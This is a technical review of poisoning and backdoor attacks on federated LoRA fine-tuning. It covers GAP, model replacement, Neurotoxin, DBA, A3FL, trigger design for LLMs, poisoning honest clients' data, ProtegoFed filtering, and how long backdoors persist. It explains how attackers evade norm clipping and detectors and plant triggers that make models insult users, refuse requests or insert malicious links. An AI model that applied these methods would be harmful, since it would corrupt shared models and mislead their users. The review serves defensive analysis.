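In January 2026, *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* presented Gradient Assembly Poisoning (GAP), an attack on factor-wise averaging. The paper claims that a malicious client can submit factors B and A that each look normal but whose product pushes the model towards wrong or harmful answers.

The paper lists four weaknesses that make this possible. The server checks B and A separately and never checks their product. It handles each layer independently, so it can miss small changes that work together across layers. A bias too small to notice in one round can build up over many. Parameters with ordinary statistics can still produce harmful behaviour. Only the first weakness is specific to LoRA, and the other three could arise just as well in full fine-tuning. The paper does link the gradual build-up to LoRA, on the grounds that updates stay in a fixed low-dimensional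 subspace. But the subspace is fixed only if one factor is frozen, and FedIT, the system under attack, trains both.

In the experiments, ten clients, two of them malicious, all took part in every round. They fine-tuned five models on Dolly, a public collection of 15,000 instructions with answers. The experiments measured BLEU (overlap with reference answers, from 0 to 1), perplexity (higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability) and several other qualities. They also counted the answers with explicitly malicious content.

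| Model | BLEU, clean → attacked | Perplexity, clean → attacked | Malicious answers, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.80 → 0.71 | 14.9 → 30.4 | 1.4% → 6.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 21.6 → 33.7 | 0.4% → 3.7% |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.81 → 0.81 | 18.0 → 38.0 | 3.1% → 5.1% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.76 → 0.57 | 21.3 → 70.1 | 0.3% → 5.6% |
| GPT-2 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 5.9 → 5.2 | 0.0% → 0.7% |

The attack had a smaller effect than the paper's abstract suggests. Malicious answers rose by two to five percentage points in the four larger models and remained a small minority. The abstract reports an increase of over 800% in factual and grammatical errors, but the highest figure in the results, 833%, is for one topic in one model, where the rate rose from 0.81% to 7.56%. Grammatical errors roughly tripled in ChatGLM-6B, nearly doubled in GPT-2, and either fell or hardly changed in the LLaMA models.

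Some of the paper's numbers contradict one another. According to the introduction, the attack lowered LLaMA-13B's BLEU score from 0.83 to 0.71, a 14.5% loss that the abstract gives as the largest reduction. In the detailed results, LLaMA-13B's score rose and ChatGLM-6B's fell by 25%. The claim that the attack preserves fluency is also hard to reconcile with perplexity that doubled in two models and more than tripled in a third. Part of the paper's evidence for this claim is that about 93% of answers still had at least ten words, but length is a poor measure of fluency.

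GAP almost completely evaded the three detectors tested. A threshold on the norms of the factors caught no malicious clients, which is unsurprising because GAP deliberately keeps each factor within the range of honest ones. Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers along the main directions of variation, also caught none and wrongly flagged 13.65% of honest cases. FoolsGold, which lowers the influence of clients that send suspiciously similar updates, caught 1.2% of malicious clients. The malicious clients worked independently, which helps an attacker evade FoolsGold.

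The experiments cannot show how much of the damage depends on factor-wise averaging, because they include no server that averages the products exactly. Pushing the shared model towards a harmful adapter would presumably have some effect with exact averaging too.

### Checking products and combined results

The paper calls the weakness irreducible and a structural property of a broad class of federated LoRA systems. Yet it also suggests, without testing the idea, that the server could check the product as well as the factors, and it warns that this would give up some of LoRA's efficiency. The warning would be justified if the server had to write out the full d×k matrix, but many checks don't require that.

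Take the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For a product of two factors,

‖BA‖² = tr((BᵀB)(AAᵀ)),

where tr, the trace, adds up the entries on the diagonal. Both BᵀB and AAᵀ are only r×r, and computing them takes on the order of (d + k)r² multiplications. For a 4096×4096 layer at rank 8, that is about 524,000. Forming BA would take 134 million, or 256 times as many. A server that already clips the norms of updates could therefore clip products at little extra cost.

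However, BA is the total change since pre-training, so an adapter that has been growing for many rounds could hide a suspicious step. The server should measure BᵢAᵢ − BA, where B and A are the factors it sent out. This difference is also a product of two thin matrices, with rank at most 2r, so the same formula applies but takes about four times as much computation.

Limiting the norms of the factors indirectly limits the product, because ‖BA‖ cannot exceed ‖B‖ · ‖A‖, but this bound is loose. For example, at rank 2, let B be the row (1, 0). The product BA is 0 if A is the column (0, 1) and 1 if A is the column (1, 0), although all three factors have norm 1.

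The size of an update is often a weak sign of whether it is harmful. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with seven to eight billion parameters to comply with harmful requests and compared the resulting weight changes with those from harmless training. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The size (norm) of the change alone had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.74 across four test settings. A score based on the direction of the change, relative to known harmful and harmless examples, had an AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00.

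Comparing directions also takes little computation. The inner product of two clients' changes is tr((BᵢᵀBⱼ)(AⱼAᵢᵀ)), and inner products are enough to calculate every angle and distance. For ten clients, computing all the norms and inner products would take about 29 million multiplications in the example layer, less than a quarter of the work of forming a single BA. Bao and colleagues examined finished models outside any federation, so the accuracy they reported may not carry over to the noisier updates of a single round.

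Even a perfect check of each client's product would not be enough under factor-wise averaging. The clients with (2, 0) and (0, 2) both submit a product of exactly zero, which no such check would reject, and the server still changes the weight by 1. The problem becomes clearer if the average is split into malicious and honest parts. If malicious clients have a combined weight s, then

B̄Ā = s²BₘAₘ + s(1 − s)(BₘAₕ + BₕAₘ) + (1 − s)²BₕAₕ,

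where Bₘ and Aₘ are the malicious clients' average factors and Bₕ and Aₕ those of the honest clients. With two malicious clients among ten, as in the GAP experiments, their own product has a weight of only 0.04, while each of the cross terms with honest factors has a weight of 0.16. A per-client product check would examine the part that counts least.

To close this hole, the server can either switch to exact aggregation, which has no cross terms, and inspect each client's product, or keep factor-wise averaging and inspect B̄Ā before applying it. With exact aggregation, the server can also check the combined result with little computation. *FraQ* (2026) stacks the factors and recovers the strength of each direction in the exact average from a small matrix, without writing out the large one. It uses these strengths to choose a rank for the new global adapter, but a server could also use them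 to look for a direction that has suddenly become dominant.

The first of GAP's four weaknesses comes from how the server is programmed, and changing the program removes it. It is not known whether a product check would have caught GAP. An adaptive attacker could also keep the products within the range expected from honest clients, though this would leave less room for harm.

Even when checking B̄Ā reveals a bad round, it may not reveal who caused it. With (2, 0) and (0, 2), leaving out either client brings the change back to 0, so both look equally responsible. Of these checks, only the combined one is still possible under secure aggregation. The server could discard the round, but the same clients might return in the next.

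## Planting a backdoor during local training

To plant a backdoor, a malicious client trains its local model on two tasks at once. One is the federation's ordinary task. The other is to produce a response of the attacker's choosing whenever the input contains the trigger. Write x ⊕ δ for an input x with the trigger δ added, y for the correct response and y* for the attacker's. The client looks for parameters w that minimise

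E[ℓ(w; x, y)] + μ · E[ℓ(w; x ⊕ δ, y*)],

where ℓ is the error on one example, E is the average over the client's data, and μ sets the balance between the tasks. The first term keeps ordinary answers intact. An attacker who controls only the data cannot set μ, but choosing what share of the examples to poison has much the same effect.

Planting a backdoor in a malicious client's local model is easier than getting it into the averaged model. Zhang, Jia and colleagues compared five backdoor attacks on an image classifier in *A3FL*, with 5 malicious clients among 100. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of images with the trigger that the model put into the attacker's chosen class. All five attacks reached an ASR of about 100% on the attackers' own local models. One, F3BA, did so as soon as the attack began, but its ASR on the averaged model stayed below 20% for the first few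 rounds.

### Dilution

Averaging weakens the backdoor because the honest clients' updates don't reinforce it, and one malicious client among ten has only a tenth of the weight. According to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), averaging cancels most of such an attacker's contribution, and the global model quickly loses the backdoor.

A simplified calculation separates these two effects. Let b be the global model's progress towards the backdoored one, from 0 to 1. In every round, one malicious client with weight p returns a model with b = 1, while honest training undoes a share h of whatever progress exists. The next value is

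b′ = p + (1 − p)(1 − h)b.

With p = 0.1 and h = 0, progress reaches 65% after ten rounds and 90% after 22, so a patient attacker succeeds without any special technique. If honest training undoes a tenth of the progress in each round, b levels off at 0.1/0.19, or 53%, however long the attack lasts. Real networks don't change this evenly, and a model halfway to the backdoored one need not have an ASR of 50%. An attacker can still increase b by scaling up the update, which raises p, or by choosing parameters that honest clients rarely change, which reduces h.

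### Scaling up the update

The 2018 paper's answer to dilution was model replacement. The attacker first trains a backdoored model w*, then divides its difference from the global model by the client's own weight pₘ in the average:

Δₘ = (w* − w) / pₘ.

When the server multiplies this update by pₘ, the division cancels out, and the new global model is

w′ = w* + Σₖ≠ₘ pₖΔₖ.

The global model now differs from the attacker's model, w*, only by the honest updates. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) explains that these updates are close to zero once training has nearly converged, so the server ends up with almost exactly w*. One malicious client in one round can be enough. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reports that model replacement needed 8 malicious participants to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor task, whereas data poisoning needed 400.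 For model replacement, the attacker must be able to set the submitted numbers directly and must know, or guess, the client's aggregation weight.

This attack is weak because it needs a large update, which a server can easily notice or shorten. With ten equally weighted clients, the attacker has to send ten times the difference between the two models. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes the attacker's best response to a server that shortens any update longer than M. During training, the attacker repeatedly pulls the local model back to within M/β of the global one, where β is the intended scaling factor, so that the scaled update is no longer than M.

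This gets the update past the server, but it gives up the advantage of model replacement. With ten clients, the malicious update can now move the global model by at most M/10 in a round, so the attacker must again build up the backdoor slowly. In experiments on text, limiting the length of updates made backdoors harder to plant but did not prevent them. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) found that a length limit lowered accuracy on three backdoor tasks with Reddit comments to between 60% and 70%, and on a task with tweets to about 43%. Adding random noise to the updates lowered accuracy on the tweet task further, to 35%.

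Scaling up malicious updates seems to work poorly on large language models, even when the server does not limit the size of updates. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) multiplied malicious LoRA updates by only 1.2 in their main experiments. When they used a factor of 2, the global model collapsed and kept repeating "2024", one of the trigger words.

### Neurotoxin, the Distributed Backdoor Attack and A3FL

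*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) changes where in the model the backdoor goes, rather than the size of the update. The attacker estimates which parameters honest training changes most, sets the gradient for those parameters to zero, and trains the backdoor into the others. Honest clients should then overwrite less of the backdoor, so the method mainly improves durability. A client can make the estimate by comparing two successive global models. The attacker therefore needs control of the local training code, but not accomplices or access to other clients' data. The method can be combined with almost any trigger.

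Neurotoxin selects parameters regardless of layer. *SDBA* (Choe, Park et al., 2025) argues that this makes the attack easier to detect. Its method first tests which layers of a language model are easiest to backdoor and confines the malicious training to those. Within some of these layers, it leaves out the parameters with the largest gradients, on the assumption that these change most often. The attacker needs the same control over local training as in Neurotoxin and must also run some preliminary experiments on the model.

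Xie, Huang and colleagues introduced the Distributed Backdoor Attack (DBA), which requires several malicious clients, in *DBA* (2020). *SoK* (2026), a review of distributed backdoors, gives the standard definition: the full trigger consists of pieces g₁ … gₖ, and each malicious client poisons its data with only one piece. In an image, the pieces might be small coloured rectangles near the corners. The attacker later presents all the pieces together. Although no client has trained on the complete pattern, the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that DBA can achieve a higher attack success rate than a single shared trigger while being harder to detect. A plausible reason is that the averaged model learns to treat each piece as some evidence for the attacker's label, so all the pieces together are strong evidence.

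Splitting the trigger requires only that the malicious clients control their data and follow a shared plan. However, *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) points out that the published attack, DBA, also scales up the malicious updates, so DBA's results do not show how well splitting works for an attacker who can only poison data.

A3FL changes the trigger itself. A trigger that works on a client's local model may fail on the global model, because honest clients or a defence have pulled the global model in another direction. The attacker cannot predict exactly where it will go, and so prepares for an unfavourable case. On receiving the global model w, the attacker makes a private copy v and searches for the trigger

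δ* = argmin_δ E[ℓ(w; x ⊕ δ, y*) + λ ℓ(v; x ⊕ δ, y*)],

while training v to minimise E[ℓ(v; x ⊕ δ, y)]. The two searches alternate. The attacker adjusts the trigger until it misleads both models, then trains the copy to classify images with the trigger correctly, and adjusts the trigger again. The copy thus stands in for a global model that is unlearning the backdoor. The constant λ determines how much weight the copy gets. At the end, the client poisons its data with the latest trigger, trains as usual and returns the update.

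To plant a backdoor during local training, an attacker needs the client's data, the global model and control over local computation, but does not need to scale the client's update. If several compromised clients take part in a round, they use the same trigger. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has this access for only a limited number of rounds.

With one compromised client among 100 and a server that limited the length of updates, A3FL reached an ASR of 99.75%, against at most 13.9% for the four other attacks. The compromised client supplied only about 1% of the updates, so it is unclear how much of this success comes from a planted backdoor. Patterns optimised against a classifier can mislead it even if nobody has tampered with its training. The private copy also seems to have contributed little in this setting, since the ASR varied by only half a percentage point across the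 weights Zhang and colleagues tried for it, including zero.

### Triggers and responses in text

A3FL changes pixel values in small steps. Text does not allow this directly, because no word is halfway between two others, and most backdoors in language models use a trigger that the attacker chose in advance. Choe and colleagues note that text has no counterpart to an obvious visual pattern, so triggers often depend on sentence structure or style. The simplest trigger is an odd word in the prompt. A complete sentence or the mention of a topic is less conspicuous, and some attacks activate only if several words appear together. A style trigger needs no particular word, and one published attack responds to questions phrased in the style of the Bible.

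A backdoor in a language model can also produce a wider range of responses than one in a classifier, which can only select an existing label. It can make the model insult the user, refuse a harmless request, give dangerous instructions or add a link to an otherwise correct answer. The attacker still uses ordinary instruction tuning, but replaces the correct response with their own.

*FedGraph* is mainly about a defence, but it also reports how attacks perform without one. Ten clients took part in every round of LoRA fine-tuning at rank 32. Four were malicious and poisoned half of their data. Chen and colleagues tested five kinds of trigger on three models with about seven billion parameters each, for four goals. The table shows the mean ASR over the five triggers, first on inputs without the trigger and then with it.

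| Attacker's goal | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative or insulting answer | 1% → 68% | 5% → 34% | 0% → 24% |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 0% → 61% | 0% → 56% | 1% → 32% |
| Wrong sentiment label | 45% → 72% | 37% → 70% | 38% → 61% |
| Compliance with a harmful request | 44% → 47% | 30% → 32% | 51% → 43% |

The first two goals produced real backdoors, since the behaviour was rare without the trigger and in many cases common with it. Individual results ranged from 7% to 92%. On LLaMA, the most effective trigger was three words that all had to appear in the prompt.

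The sentiment figures are higher but reflect a smaller effect of the trigger, because the models often gave the attacker's label without it too. For harmful requests, the trigger made almost no difference, and Mistral complied more often without it. The malicious clients had made the models more compliant in general, so what Chen and colleagues call a jailbreak backdoor behaved more like a safety attack. They offer a similar explanation, that the attack rewards a broad willingness to answer, which the model need not link to particular words.

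The models may also have stopped working. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 255,749 for plain averaging, while picking every token uniformly at random from LLaMA's vocabulary would give about 32,000 (lower is better). Either the fine-tuned models had largely broken down or the measurement was wrong. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence that these attacks meet the first half of the attacker's objective.

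Dilution was severe when fewer clients were malicious. With one malicious client among ten, the mean ASR over the five triggers was 10%, and three of the triggers never worked. The mean ASR was 16% with two malicious clients and 38% with three. By contrast, a single malicious client in Li and colleagues' experiment planted its backdoor almost perfectly, but the model was a small news classifier and training lasted 50 rounds. Chen and colleagues trained for 20 rounds according to their main text and 10 according to their appendix. Raising the poisoned share of the malicious clients' data from 20% to 80% increased the mean ASR from 28% to 75%.

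### Poisoned data among honest clients

An attacker can poison data that many honest clients will later collect, which avoids dilution without controlling any client. Organisations often fine-tune models on public datasets, crowd-sourced examples or conversations with users, and an outsider can contribute to all of these. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) study this situation in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. Every client and the server follow the protocol, and nobody in the federation knows that some of the training data is malicious.

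Zhao and colleagues distinguish injected triggers, such as meaningless letter combinations, from natural triggers, such as the word "Firstly", which already occur in ordinary text. In a conversation with ChatGPT, a user told the model to add a malicious link whenever a question contained such natural triggers, and the model did so. If a company later trained on that conversation, the model might learn to add the link without being told to. A filter that looks for strange words would not flag the question.

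In the experiments, ten clients fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B on factual questions for 100 rounds, using LoRA at rank 4. An attack succeeded if the model answered a question containing the trigger with the attacker's response. The paper's main result is an attack success rate (ASR) of over 85% with less than 10% of the training data poisoned. When 10% of the data was poisoned and spread over all clients, the ASR was between 93% and 99.5%, and natural triggers worked about as well as injected ones. With 2% poisoned, the ASR was still above 70%.

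The distribution of the poison matters as much as the amount. When one of ten clients had poison in 10% of its data, the ASR stayed below 1%. With four such clients, it exceeded 60%. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, the poison from those four makes up 4% of the total. Half that amount, spread across all the clients, produced an ASR of over 70%. Spreading the poison is more effective because every update then pushes the model towards the same backdoor, while differences between the clients' ordinary data partly cancel out in the average.

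To measure this common push, Zhao and colleagues treat it as a signal. They write the update of an affected client, one with poisoned data, as

Δₖ ≈ (1 − λ′)Δₖᵗᵃˢᵏ + λ′Δₖᵇᵈ + εₖ,

where Δₖᵗᵃˢᵏ is what the client learns from clean data, Δₖᵇᵈ is what it learns from poisoned data, λ′ is the weight of the poisoned part, and εₖ is noise. The direction of the backdoor is unknown, so they estimate it from the difference between the mean update of the affected clients and that of the clean clients:

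v = (Δ̄ₐ − Δ̄꜀) / ‖Δ̄ₐ − Δ̄꜀‖.

They then split the global update Δ into a part that points along v and a remainder at right angles to it. The Backdoor Signal-to-Noise Ratio (BSNR) compares the squared lengths of these two parts:

BSNR = ‖Projᵥ(Δ)‖² / ‖Δ − Projᵥ(Δ)‖².

If an update moves the model 3 units along v and 4 units perpendicular to v, the BSNR is 9/16, or about 0.56. The "noise" in the denominator comes mostly from learning the ordinary task.

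During training, the ratio rose quickly, peaked and then declined slowly. The peak came earlier when more clients had poisoned data. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the model making few errors on poisoned examples once it has learned the backdoor. Those examples then produce almost no gradient, so the affected clients' updates look like everyone else's. A server that started checking updates late in training might therefore miss a backdoor that was fully in place.

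The peak BSNR was highest when half the clients had poisoned data. Above that share, the attack became stronger but the measured BSNR fell, because too few clean clients remained for a reliable comparison. If every client has some poisoned data, the BSNR is undefined because there is no clean group. Computing it also requires knowing in advance which clients are affected, so it can help researchers understand an attack but cannot detect one.

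Defences that exclude suspicious clients face the same difficulty. Zhao and colleagues tested Krum, which keeps an update that lies close to its neighbours, and FreqFed, which groups updates by their frequency patterns and keeps the largest group. Both held the attack success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, so the abstract's claim that existing defences are "fundamentally ineffective" is too broad. Both failed when more than half the clients had poisoned data. If every client has some, excluding clients cannot remove all the poison from the federation. Rejecting a client also discards its honest data, which may make up 90% or more of the total.

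### Filtering examples with ProtegoFed

If excluding clients does not help, the clients can try to remove the poisoned examples before training. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, first tried GraCeFul, an existing filter for a single organisation's data, at each of ten clients separately. With a Llama model, it missed about half of the poisoned examples, and the ASR remained at 86% or more. Each client had too little data to separate poisoned from clean examples reliably. ProtegoFed therefore lets clients exchange information through the server without sending any examples. It runs once, before the first round, in three steps.

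1. Each client calculates, for every training example, the gradient of the LoRA matrix B in the model's last layer, meaning the change to B that would reduce the error on that example. It converts this gradient into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, a method familiar from image compression, reduces the result to two dimensions and groups similar examples. The client sends the server only the average frequency pattern of the largest group. If the groups are too indistinct, it treats all its examples as clean.
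2. The server groups the averages it has received. It takes the largest group, calculates that group's own average and sends this global reference to every client.
3. Each client adds the reference to its data as one more point and repeats the grouping. It keeps the examples that land in the same group as the reference and discards the others.

The method relies on clean questions having many different answers, while a typical backdoor links many questions to one response. Earlier research suggests that networks learn such a simple relation faster and that it shows up in the lower frequencies. The second step protects clients whose data is mostly poisoned. Such a client would at first mistake the poisoned group for the clean one, and the reference from the other clients corrects the error.

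The choice of B over A was important. On one dataset, gradients of B identified all the poisoned examples, while gradients of A identified only 37%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the random starting values of A, but a simpler explanation is that the gradient for A is zero for every example before training, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The gradient for A is Bᵀ multiplied by the gradient for the full matrix BA, and B starts at zero.

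In the main tests, 25 clients trained Vicuna-7B or similar models on four question-answering datasets, and 10% of each client's data was poisoned. The triggers were words, a sentence, a combination of words in different parts of the prompt, and a biblical style. An attack succeeded if the model produced the attacker's fixed sentence, which invited the user to click a link. Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from 21% to nearly 100%. With ProtegoFed, it was 0.00% in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the filter found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples.

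Robust aggregation did much worse. With the simple word trigger, Krum, FreqFed, the median and the trimmed mean all left an ASR of at least 74%. With the biblical style on one dataset, they reduced it from 99% to between 8% and 20%, so they sometimes work even when the poison is scattered.

On one dataset, the three steps took 12.43, 0.07 and 0.39 seconds, about 1% of the time needed for 100 rounds of training, and training on the smaller filtered datasets saved more time than the steps took. However, the first step has to process every example separately, and the datasets were small. For three of them, 25 clients had 5,000 examples between them, or 200 each. When there was no poison to remove, the filter still discarded some clean data, which lowered accuracy by between 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points.

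The filter discarded more clean examples when the poison was unevenly distributed. On one dataset, it still found 98% to 99% of the poisoned examples, but the reported scores imply that nearly half of the examples it removed were clean. A hospital with unusual patients might lose the examples that made its participation worthwhile. The tests used general-knowledge questions, so they did not measure this risk.

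The second step depends on clean data forming the largest group. Zhao and colleagues gave 60% of the clients datasets that were 70% poisoned, and the filter still found 99% of the poisoned examples. But the poison came from two attackers with different triggers, each affecting 30% of the clients, so the 40% with mostly clean data were still the largest group. A single attacker who reached the same 60% would probably control the global reference. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if most of the data is poisoned at every client.

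The test of ProtegoFed against an adaptive attacker is weak because the attack hardly worked. The attacker linked one trigger to four different responses to make the backdoor look less uniform. ProtegoFed found only 62% of the poisoned examples, but the attack success rate (ASR) was just 0.75% even without a filter. An attacker who could reliably teach the model varied responses might be a more serious threat. It would be useful to test the filter on poisoned examples that give a different harmful answer to each request.

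ProtegoFed also needs honest clients. A malicious one can skip the filtering, train on poisoned data and send the server a false frequency average. When up to 40% of the clients did this, the honest clients still found more than 99% of the poisoned examples in their own data, but the malicious updates continued to enter the global model. Zhao and colleagues report that combining ProtegoFed with FreqFed removed the backdoor. The server must then see each client's update as well as its frequency average. With ProtegoFed alone, the server needs only the average, so secure aggregation could still hide the updates.

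## How long a backdoor lasts and what the LoRA rank does to it

After the last malicious client leaves, honest clients' updates gradually overwrite the backdoor. In a federation that runs for months, the harm depends on how long this takes. Vuillod and colleagues measured it at several LoRA ranks. At a low rank, the backdoor disappeared sooner if the attacker had 30 rounds to plant it, but lasted longer if the attacker had 200.

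### Measuring lifespan and convergence

To measure persistence, researchers choose a threshold and count how long the ASR stays above it. Zhang and colleagues, who devised Neurotoxin, mostly used 50%, and Vuillod and colleagues used 60%. The second group also measured how fast the attack takes hold. If wₜ is the global model after round t, their two quantities are

60%-lifespan = the largest t with ASR(wₜ) > 60%,

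95%-convergence time = the smallest t with ASR(wₜ) > 95%.

They calculate a convergence time for ordinary accuracy in the same way.

Studies measure a backdoor's lifespan from different starting points. Zhang and colleagues count from the first round without the attacker, and *Chameleon* (2023), another durable attack on image models, also ties its definition to the round in which poisoning ends. Vuillod and colleagues' formula gives a round number counted from the start of training. If the attack runs for the first 200 rounds and the ASR drops below the threshold 130 rounds later, the lifespan is 130 by the first convention and 330 by the second.

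Some published lifespans are only lower bounds, because the experiment ended while the backdoor still worked. In *Infighting in the Dark* (2024), a study of several attackers with different target labels, two attacks still had an attack success rate above 90% when training stopped, 900 rounds after the attackers had left.

### A short attack window

Vuillod and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer with 86 million parameters to sort satellite pictures from the EuroSAT dataset into ten types of land use. Five of the 100 clients were malicious, and each of the 1,500 training rounds used a sample of 10 clients. The server shortened any update that exceeded a fixed length. In the baseline attack, the simplest one, the malicious clients added a small red square to a quarter of their pictures and labeled those pictures with the attacker's class, which poisoned about 1.25% of all the training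 data. The ASR was the share of test pictures with the square that the model put into that class.

The researchers compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 2, 8 and 32. At rank 2, the clients trained 81,400 parameters, less than a thousandth of the model. Every version still reached about 97% accuracy on ordinary pictures, so failure to learn the task did not cause the differences in the backdoor.

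With an attack window of 30 rounds, a low rank seemed to act as a defence. When the window closed, the baseline attack had an ASR of 92% at rank 32, 87% at rank 8 and 83% at rank 2. These gaps are small, but the backdoors planted at lower ranks also faded much sooner. For A3FL, which keeps adjusting its trigger, the 60%-lifespan was 400 rounds at rank 32 and 90 at rank 8. Full fine-tuning didn't fit the pattern. Its lifespans varied widely between attacks, although one would expect it to behave like a very high rank.

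The attack window had closed while the ASR was still rising, so the comparison reflected both how well the attacker had planted the backdoor and how well the model retained it. To separate the two, Vuillod and colleagues varied the length of the window under full fine-tuning. The ASR was 93.5% after 40 rounds of attack, 99.1% after 70 and 99.8% after 100. The backdoor planted over 100 rounds lasted more than three times as long as the one planted over 40, although their ASRs at the end of the attack differed by only about six percentage points.

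### Moderate fitting and early stopping

The backdoor takes hold late because training has two stages, which Zhu and co-authors described at NeurIPS 2022 for language models that a single organisation trains on poisoned data. In the first stage, which they call moderate fitting, the model mainly learns features useful for the ordinary task. In the second, it overfits and also learns the backdoor.

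The federated experiments show the same sequence. At rank 2, the model reached 95% accuracy in round 12. Malicious clients took part from the start, but the ASR began to rise only at about round 15 and reached 95% in round 53.

| Baseline attack on EuroSAT | Full fine-tuning | Rank 32 | Rank 8 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds to 95% accuracy | 7 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Rounds to 95% ASR | 29 | 30 | 32 | 53 |

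A server could therefore stop training as soon as the model is good enough, a practice known as early stopping. At rank 2, stopping in round 12 would have lowered accuracy by about two points compared with the full run and left the backdoor almost entirely ineffective. A low rank makes early stopping easier to apply, because it widens the gap between the two convergence times from 22 rounds under full fine-tuning to 41.

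Early stopping doesn't help a federation that has to keep learning from new data. It also gives little protection against an attacker who joins late, after the model has learned the ordinary task. Zhang and colleagues began attacking a word-prediction model after about 2,000 rounds of training, and 40 rounds were enough for the baseline attack to succeed every time.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPA*, assert the opposite, that a model learns a backdoor faster than its ordinary task because the trigger is conspicuous and appears often. Both accounts could be right about different models. The backdoor is easy to learn on a malicious client's own data, where a quarter of the examples may carry the trigger. But the global model averages this client's update with those of clients whose data doesn't contain the trigger, and a pre-trained model already has much of what the ordinary task requires.

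Zhu and co-authors found in 2022 that standard LoRA did not prevent a backdoor, because the model learned it within a few passes over the poisoned data. To slow this learning, they had to join all the weight matrices into one and apply a single low-rank adapter to the result. In a federation, averaging with honest clients spreads the learning over dozens of rounds, so the rank of an ordinary adapter makes a visible difference.

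### A long attack window

Vuillod and colleagues repeated the experiment with a window of 200 rounds, long enough for the baseline attack to reach an ASR of 95% at every rank. The order of the ranks reversed, so the backdoor now lasted longer at lower ranks. The table gives the 60%-lifespan for the baseline attack. The order was the same on two other datasets, GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals), and in a EuroSAT run with only two malicious clients.

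| Experiment | Full fine-tuning | Rank 32 | Rank 8 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 330 | 767 | 960 | over 1,500 |
| GTSRB | 365 | 699 | 887 | 986 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 200 | 203 | 230 |
| EuroSAT, two malicious clients | 369 | 577 | 587 | 589 |

It is unclear from which round the backdoor's lifespan is counted. Under full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the ASR passed 95% in round 30, and the malicious clients stayed until round 200. The printed formula would imply that the ASR fell below 60% for good in round 90, which is very unlikely while those clients were still attacking, so the lifespan given for this setting makes sense only if it is counted from the end of the attack. But a run of 1,500 rounds has only 1,300 left after a 200-round attack, so a lifespan of "over 1,500" makes sense only if it is counted from the start, or if it means that the backdoor still worked when the experiment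 ended.

The interpretation of the EuroSAT values changes the size of the effect but not the order of the ranks. If the values count rounds from the end of the attack, the backdoor lasted 2.3 times as long at rank 32 as under full fine-tuning. If they are indices of training rounds, it lasted 567 rounds after the attack at rank 32 and 130 under full fine-tuning, a ratio of more than four.

The effect of rank was also much weaker in two of the four experiments. On CIFAR-10, LoRA at any rank preserved the backdoor for at least twice as long as full fine-tuning, but going from rank 32 to rank 2 added only 30 rounds. With two malicious clients on EuroSAT, the backdoor lasted almost equally long at all three ranks. The attack there needed 186 rounds to reach an ASR of 95% at rank 2, compared with 88 at rank 32. This left an attacker at rank 2 only 14 rounds to consolidate the backdoor, so even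 a 200-round window may have been too short.

Stronger attacks on EuroSAT did not change the order. Vuillod and colleagues raised the poisoned share of the malicious clients' data to 50% and 100%, and in another run doubled the number of malicious clients to ten. Doubling the number of malicious clients sped up the attack, but poisoning more of their data made little difference, probably because the server limited the length of updates. The lifespan at rank 2 was 1,166 rounds with half the data poisoned, 1,254 with ten malicious clients and over 1,500 with all the data poisoned. These values don't rise steadily with the attacker's resources, so a single lifespan at rank 2 is probably uncertain by several hundred rounds.

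### Why the order reverses

A single cause could explain both results: a low rank slows down all learning, including the learning that erases the backdoor. Let b be the backdoor's strength, from 0 to 1. In every round of the attack, training closes a share a of the remaining gap to 1. Afterwards, honest training removes a share h of whatever strength is left. After an attack of T rounds,

b = 1 − (1 − a)ᵀ,

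and the strength falls to 0.6 after another ln(b/0.6) / −ln(1 − h) rounds. Suppose a is 0.08 and h is 0.01 at a high rank, and that a low rank halves both.

| | Strength after 30 rounds | Then lasts | Strength after 200 rounds | Then lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rank | 0.92 | 42 rounds | 1.00 | 51 rounds |
| Low rank | 0.71 | 32 rounds | 1.00 | 102 rounds |

After the short attack, the low-rank backdoor starts so much weaker that it disappears first, even though it fades half as fast. After the long attack, both backdoors start equally strong, so the one that fades more slowly lasts longer.

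Real backdoors continue to gain durability after the ASR has reached 100%, which this model ignores. In the word-prediction experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the baseline attack always succeeded after 40 rounds, yet with one set of trigger phrases the backdoor lasted 11 rounds after a 40-round attack and 55 after a 100-round one. The ASR measures only whether the attacker's answer ranks first, and further training can increase that answer's lead over the others. In the long-window experiment on EuroSAT, the rank-2 model reached an ASR of 95% last, so it had fewer rounds than the other models to gain durability this way. It still kept the backdoor longest, which strengthens the case that low rank slows forgetting.

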